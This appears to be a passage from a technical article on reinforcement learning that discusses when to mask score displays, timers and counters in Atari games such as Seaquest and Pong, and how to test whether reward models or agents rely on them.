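The AutoResetWrapper hides the end of an episode. When a game ends, it starts a new one, returns the new game's first image and reports that the episode is still going on. A separate time limit makes every episode 100 steps long. The restart is still visible in the stacked images. The tutorial stacks them after applying the wrapper, so a stack briefly contains images from both games. If the score is on the screen, the learner can also see it fall back to 0. The wrapper also stores the last image of the old game in the extra information.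 A score mask added on top would leave this copy uncovered, because the mask does not change the extra information.

The displayed score is probably easy to exploit in this set-up. A program compares the clips in place of a person, using the game's rewards. The tutorial uses a preprocessing tool from Stable-Baselines3 that reduces each reward to −1, 0 or 1, so the program in effect counts the steps on which the player scored. A reward model that counts changes in the displayed score would nearly always agree with the program.

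The tutorial's run doesn't show whether this happens. To save time, it uses only 15 comparisons of 10-step clips, and the finished reward model agrees with 47% of them, about the rate expected by chance. The tutorial recommends much longer training for real use, and a reward model trained that way without a mask may learn to read the score.

An experimenter can also avoid masks by giving the learner a list of objects instead of an image. OCAtari's code for Beam Rider lists the player's ship, its shots and the torpedoes as game objects, and lists lives and other displays separately. The experimenter can remove the displays by leaving out the second list, without specifying any screen coordinates. This also removes the life counter, even if the agent needs it.

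### What the agent loses

Removing a signal does little harm if the agent did not need it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) tested a mask that hides everything except detected objects. The masked agents performed about as well as agents trained on the full image, or better, and coped better when the researchers altered the game. But most of what this mask hides is background, so we cannot infer from this result what happens when a mask covers a counter that the rules depend on. Covering the scoreboard improved results on new levels in the Sonic experiment, but removing the score in Michaud's experiment lowered the returns even of agents trained on the true reward.

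In Seaquest, the score display can be useless to one agent and important to another. The player gets an extra submarine at 10,000 points. The agents in Michaud's experiment fell far short of that on average, so the score could not have helped them anticipate one. For a strong player with no submarines in reserve, the difference between 5,000 and 9,980 points matters, because at 9,980 hitting one more enemy may earn an extra submarine.

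As a rough estimate, the agent in the earlier example, which earns 0.05 points per step, can expect a return of 3.2 when it is on its last life with about 100 steps left. A reserve submarine that lasts another 100 steps raises this to 4.3, so a hit that earns one is worth about 2.1, compared with 1 for an ordinary hit. That may justify a risk the agent should otherwise avoid, but an agent that cannot see the score has to treat both hits alike.

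Oxygen matters at every level of play, so hiding the gauge from the agent has a large cost and almost no benefit.

### Two questions

In most cases, the decision to remove a signal depends on whether the learner has to infer the reward and whether the signal will be present, and mean the same thing, when the system goes into use.

If the learner has to infer the reward, the experimenter should cover every display that tracks the reward, even those that will still be there later, because the method is meant for tasks without a scoreboard. This applies only to the reward model. The agent trained on that model's predictions may need some of the same displays to play well, and which ones it should see depends on the answer to the second question.

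If the agent receives the true reward, only the second question matters. A signal that will be present and keep its meaning belongs in the input, even if the designer has to add it because the screen lacks it. A signal that will disappear or change its meaning should be removed, or varied so much in training that the agent cannot rely on it. Agents trained with algorithms such as PPO use their value function only during training, so the value function can still receive a signal that the finished agent will not have. This doesn't work for DQN, which also needs its value estimates to choose actions after training.

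If a Pong agent receives the true reward and will play ordinary matches to 21, the match score should stay in its observations, because it will still be there and mean the same thing. If some matches will end at 11, a score of 10 can mean either that the match is nearly over or that it is half finished. Showing the points each side still needs would solve this, because needing one more point means the same in both kinds of match.

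A Seaquest reward model has to infer the reward, so the score should be covered. The reserve submarines should be covered too, because they reveal when the score passes a multiple of 10,000, and so should the count of rescued divers, because it determines the bonus for surfacing. The agent needs to see the divers, the oxygen and the reserve submarines. Brown's team covered the divers and the oxygen for their reward model, which is a reasonable precaution as long as the agent can see them.

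If the agent will play the levels it trained on, with the same timing, a level timer keeps its meaning, and an agent that memorises when to jump will keep succeeding. On new levels, a given clock reading no longer matches the same point in the level, so the agent's policy should not see the clock. The value function can still see it if it is a separate network. If the best move depends on the time in every level, for example because a door closes after 60 seconds, the agent needs the clock, and training on many different layouts is a better way to discourage memorising.

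When a time limit exists only for training, as with the walking robot that a simulator resets every 20 seconds, the learner should bootstrap through the reset. The designer should not add a countdown, and should mask one if the simulator displays it. Bootstrapping also makes it less of a concern that a recurrent network can count steps, since an agent whose return doesn't depend on the reset has no reason to prepare for it.

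### Checking that it worked

The quickest way to check a score mask is to compare images before any network sees them. The experimenter takes saved game situations, writes several different scores into the console's memory for each, lets the game redraw its screen, and preprocesses the resulting images. If the mask works, images that differ only in the score should come out identical, pixel for pixel. This would catch a mask with its rows and columns swapped, or one that the preprocessing bypasses.

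That check covers only the display the experimenter thought of. To find others, the experimenter can train a small network to predict reward from the screen with the playing field covered. If the network does better than chance, something outside the playing field, such as a flash or a reserve counter, still carries reward information. Song's scoreboard-only agent was a similar test.

If the learner has seen the display during training, the experimenter needs to compare its behaviour under true and false displays. For a reward model, this means separating the digits from the event that earns the points. Here is what two different Seaquest models would predict:

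| What happens on the screen | Model that recognises hits | Model that reads the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, and the score rises | 1 | 1 |
| Hit, but the score stays the same | 1 | 0 |
| No hit, but the score rises | 0 | 1 |
| No hit, and the score stays the same | 0 | 0 |

Only the situations in the first and last rows occur in ordinary play, and the two models agree on both. Michaud's team tested something close to the second row when they removed the score, but reported no test of the third.

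An experimenter can test whether an agent depends on the displayed score by having it play full games from the same starting points with true and altered scores, as Atrey's team did in Amidar, and comparing both its actions and its returns. The experimenter also needs to alter an unimportant patch of the same size as a control, because any change to the image may disturb the network a little. If the false score changes the agent's play no more than the control does, the agent probably doesn't depend on the score.

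A saliency map is a good way to choose which display to alter, but it can't replace the test. Weitkamp and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps because it works from the network's last image-processing layer. They computed the maps only for the part of the network that chooses actions, not the part that estimates value. In Beam Rider, the maps highlighted the remaining torpedoes even when the agent's chosen action would not fire one. In Seaquest, the maps showed little activity on the oxygen bar as the agent ran out of air, and the researchers suggested that the agent had never connected an empty bar with the end of the episode.

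That may be right, but the agent's value estimate could have fallen with the oxygen without affecting its moves, and the maps would not have shown it. Huber and colleagues also cite work that questions whether such maps reflect an agent's reasoning. Their own method is closer to a test. It generates an image that differs as little as possible from the original but should make the agent choose a different action, and the researchers then check whether it does. A simpler experiment would be to refill only the oxygen bar in the frames before the Seaquest agent died, which would be enough to show whether the agent's choices and value estimates depended on the bar.
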